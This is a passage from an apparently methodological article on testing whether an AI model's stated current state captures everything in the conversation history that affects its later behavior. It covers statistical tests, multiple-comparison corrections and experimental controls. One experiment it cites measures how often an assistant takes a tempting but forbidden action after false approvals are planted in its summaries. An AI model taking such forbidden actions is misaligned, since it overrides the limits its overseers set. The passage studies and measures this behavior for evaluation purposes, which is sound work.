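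Whole-text tests can detect differences that may not matter to the tester. For example, an assistant may mention a file name from earlier in the conversation and otherwise behave identically. This is hidden path dependence, but a tester worried about deletions should read some of the replies before drawing conclusions.

### When the tester has only logs

A researcher who has only a log of finished conversations, and so can't fork them, has to test whether the continuation is independent of the history given the statement, using whatever combinations of history and statement occurred. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions when the variable being conditioned on is continuous. If a test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which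 conditional independence holds, it will also detect a failure of conditional independence at most 5% of the time, no matter how severe the failure is or how much data there is.

If the stated state were a continuous variable, no two observations would share exactly the same value, so a tester could never compare cases where different histories led to the same statement. A sufficiently intricate dependence on the statement alone can then look like a dependence on the history. Text isn't continuous, but free-form statements repeat so rarely that a tester faces much the same difficulty.

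The theorem doesn't apply when the statement takes only a few values, such as "open" and "cautious". The tester can then run an ordinary test within each value and combine the results. Shah and Peters also note that conditional independence is testable if the tester knows the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable. A forked experiment meets both conditions, because the statement is the same in every copy and the tester decides how many runs each history gets. Shuffling the history labels therefore gives a valid test.

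The result covers only the statements and histories in the experiment, and extending it to other statements still requires assumptions. Even an ordinary two-sample test can't have high power against every possible difference.

For logs, Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions a tester can judge. The tester predicts the behavior from the statement, separately predicts a feature of the history from the statement, and checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. For example, the assistant might be more cautious than predicted in the same conversations where the user scolded it more than predicted. The history would then help predict the behavior beyond what the statement does, provided both predictions were good enough.

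In *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) extend conditional independence tests to text by first converting it into embeddings. They found that summaries of speeches in the German parliament contain information about the speaker's party or gender beyond what the speech itself contains. The same method could test whether an assistant's continuation contains information about a feature of the history beyond what its stated current state contains.

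The embedding of the statement must preserve the relevant information in the text. Otherwise, a tester could blame the history for a difference that was plain in the statement's wording. Simnacher and colleagues simulated cases where the null hypothesis was true but the embedding left out some relevant information. In one case, the false alarm rate was 6% with 1,000 observations, 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. More data makes this error worse because the test becomes better at detecting what the embedding dropped. Adding another embedding, trained on the task, reduced the rate at 10,000 observations to 38%.

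### Testing how far back the dependence goes

If a log contains only coded replies, the tester can ask whether the last one is enough to predict the next. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) compares a first-order Markov chain with a second-order one, which also uses the state before the current one. It scores them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters:

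ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well a chain fits the record, and k is the number of probabilities to estimate for that chain. A negative ΔAIC favors the second-order chain. For the toy assistant, k is 2 for the first-order chain and 4 for the second-order chain. In a record of 200 replies, ΔAIC would be around −15, so the test would usually show that the last reply isn't sufficient.

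With two extra parameters, ΔAIC falls below zero about 14% of the time even when the last reply is sufficient. Requiring a value below −2 lowers the false alarm rate to about 5%.

The paper also shows that a plausible check can miss the dependence. In 15 simulated sets of agent records, the next state depended on the last two. A test that looked only at how long successful runs took to finish accepted the first-order chain every time, while AIC rejected it every time. Because the records were simulated, they show that the AIC test works, but not how often it is needed for real agents.

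A positive result from a log still has other explanations. The higher-order dependence in *Old Habits Die Hard*, for example, could come partly from similar questions appearing together. Giving every copy of a forked conversation the same follow-up questions rules out that explanation.

### Many comparisons and clustered runs

Ten pairs of histories and five follow-ups make 50 comparisons. If no history had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.1% here. Telling rates of 0.4 and 0.8 apart then takes 50 runs per history instead of 23, and telling 0.10 and 0.15 apart takes about 1,490 instead of about 690.

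*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the larger ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a survey of many behaviors better than a claim about one pair. A tester can also screen all 50 comparisons, pick the most striking one and repeat it with fresh runs. The repeat needs no correction because it is a single comparison.

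Repeated runs cause a different problem when the claim is about a type of history. Suppose a tester wants to know whether scolding makes assistants ask more often, and runs 20 scolded conversations 50 times each. Those 1,000 runs are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about scolding, because each conversation has its own peculiarities. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

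design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the number of runs per history, and ρ is the share of the variation in behavior that comes from differences between histories of the same type. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 170 independent ones. Running 200 conversations five times each would be equivalent to about 710. The tester should therefore collect more conversations to support a claim about scolding in general, but run the same two histories more often to support a claim about those two in particular.

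When all the histories end in the same statement, ρ also measures hidden path dependence. If the statement were sufficient, ρ would be zero, because runs from the same history would be no more alike than runs from different histories. For a yes-or-no behavior and small differences, the shortfall is about 0.72 × ρ bits.

Standard corrections for clustering are unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 and reports that, with 11 to 20, tests at a nominal 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. A simpler solution is to reduce each history to one number. Chu calculated the share of runs with the behavior for each version of a summary, then counted how many summaries had a higher or lower share after an edit. In the planned test of false restrictions, the share fell for eight summaries and rose for five, so the p-value was 0.58 even with 296 runs.

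### Controls

Some controls protect the conclusion that the history matters, and others protect the explanation of why.

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Rerun copies without any edit | Mistaking ordinary variation between runs for the effect of an edit |
| Match the length of the histories in tokens | Attributing an effect of length to what the history contained |
| Use several paraphrases of the statement | Mistaking a quirk of one wording for missing information |
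| Ask for the statement in a separate copy | Letting the question change the behavior under test |
| Fix the model version and mix the order of runs | Mistaking a change in the service for an effect of the history |
| Plant a difference that ought to matter | Mistaking an insensitive test for a sufficient statement |

Reruns can vary considerably even when nothing has been edited. *The Replay Gap* (2026) forked the runs of software agents, let either the same model or a different one continue, and measured how far the later actions departed from the original run, with 0 meaning identical actions. After early forks in one set of runs, the average departure was 0.63 when the smaller model continued its own run and 0.93 when a larger model took over. For runs started by the larger model, the figures were 0.19 and 0.91. A tester who assumed that an unedited rerun would repeat the original would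 greatly overestimate the effect of editing the smaller model's history.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't by itself make a model's output repeatable. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) cites evidence that models on local machines can give repeatable output if the operator controls the random seed, batch size and decoding settings, while commercial services often add variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated runs of the same tests at temperature 0 in which accuracy varied by more than ten percentage points. Longer replies are more likely to differ between runs because every token is another chance to diverge, as *Beyond Reproducibility* points out. Temperature 0 is also a poor way to test for differences in probability. If the probability that an assistant asks before deleting is 0.51 after one history and 0.49 after another, always picking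 the more likely option can turn a difference of two percentage points into a difference of 100.

Restoring a session can also introduce error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from them with a fixed program instead of a model. Restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, and saving that position removed every difference. Two sets of copies from the same faulty restoration can still be compared with each other, but the tester can't assume that either set shows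 what would have happened in the original session.

If a long history makes an assistant careless and a short one doesn't, the assistant's stated current state is insufficient, whatever the histories contained. Researchers need to match the histories' lengths only if they also want to show that the content caused the difference. Counting tokens is better than counting words, because the histories that Li and colleagues matched by words still differed substantially in tokens.

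On the replacement reading, the statement should also keep its role in the conversation instead of moving into a user message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved false claims, unchanged, from a model's own reasoning to messages from a user, a tool or a memory system. After the move, the model openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

Companies can also change a model during an experiment. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 gave outputs that differed detectably from those of the released weights. Mixing the order of the runs spreads the effect of any change evenly across the histories. The tester can check for a change by sending the same prompts before and after the experiment and comparing the replies. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a similar method, comparing features of the generated text.

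Planting a difference on purpose shows whether the test can detect one. Chu wrote false approvals into summaries and then replaced them with neutral text, which reduced the tempting but forbidden action from 53 of 142 runs to 1. This result makes a null result from the same setup more informative, at least for effects of similar size.

### What a passed test shows

A test that finds no difference may have had too few runs to detect one. Rauba and colleagues similarly note that a negative result with their embeddings means only that the test found no change in meaning by that measure. The confidence interval is more useful than just reporting whether the test found a difference. If the behavior occurs in about 10% of 690 runs after each of two histories, the 95% interval for the difference extends about three percentage points either way. The tester can then rule out a ten-point difference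 but not a two-point one.

A tester who wants to show that two rates are close should choose the number of runs for that purpose. Showing that two rates near 10% differ by less than five points takes about 620 runs per history, again with 80% power, if the true rates are equal. For a behavior that never occurs, n runs rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. An assistant that never does so in 100 runs might still delete something without asking 3% of the time.

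More runs with the same follow-up messages won't reveal a difference that appears only after other messages. Suppose one user message in 1,000 would reveal a difference between two histories. A random sample of 100 messages has a 90% chance of including no such message, and the tester would need about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the difference has to be large enough to detect in the runs that use that message.

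Choosing messages deliberately works better, because the tester knows how the histories differ and can write follow-ups about that difference. For example, if the user complained about a deletion in one history, the tester can ask the model to delete files again. Some messages, such as a request to repeat the user's first message, would get different replies after almost any two histories, so the tester has to decide in advance which follow-ups count and how many turns to allow.

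A finite test can therefore refute sufficiency but not prove it. Passing supports the narrower claim that, for the histories, follow-ups and model version tested, any difference in the measured behavior is probably smaller than a stated size.
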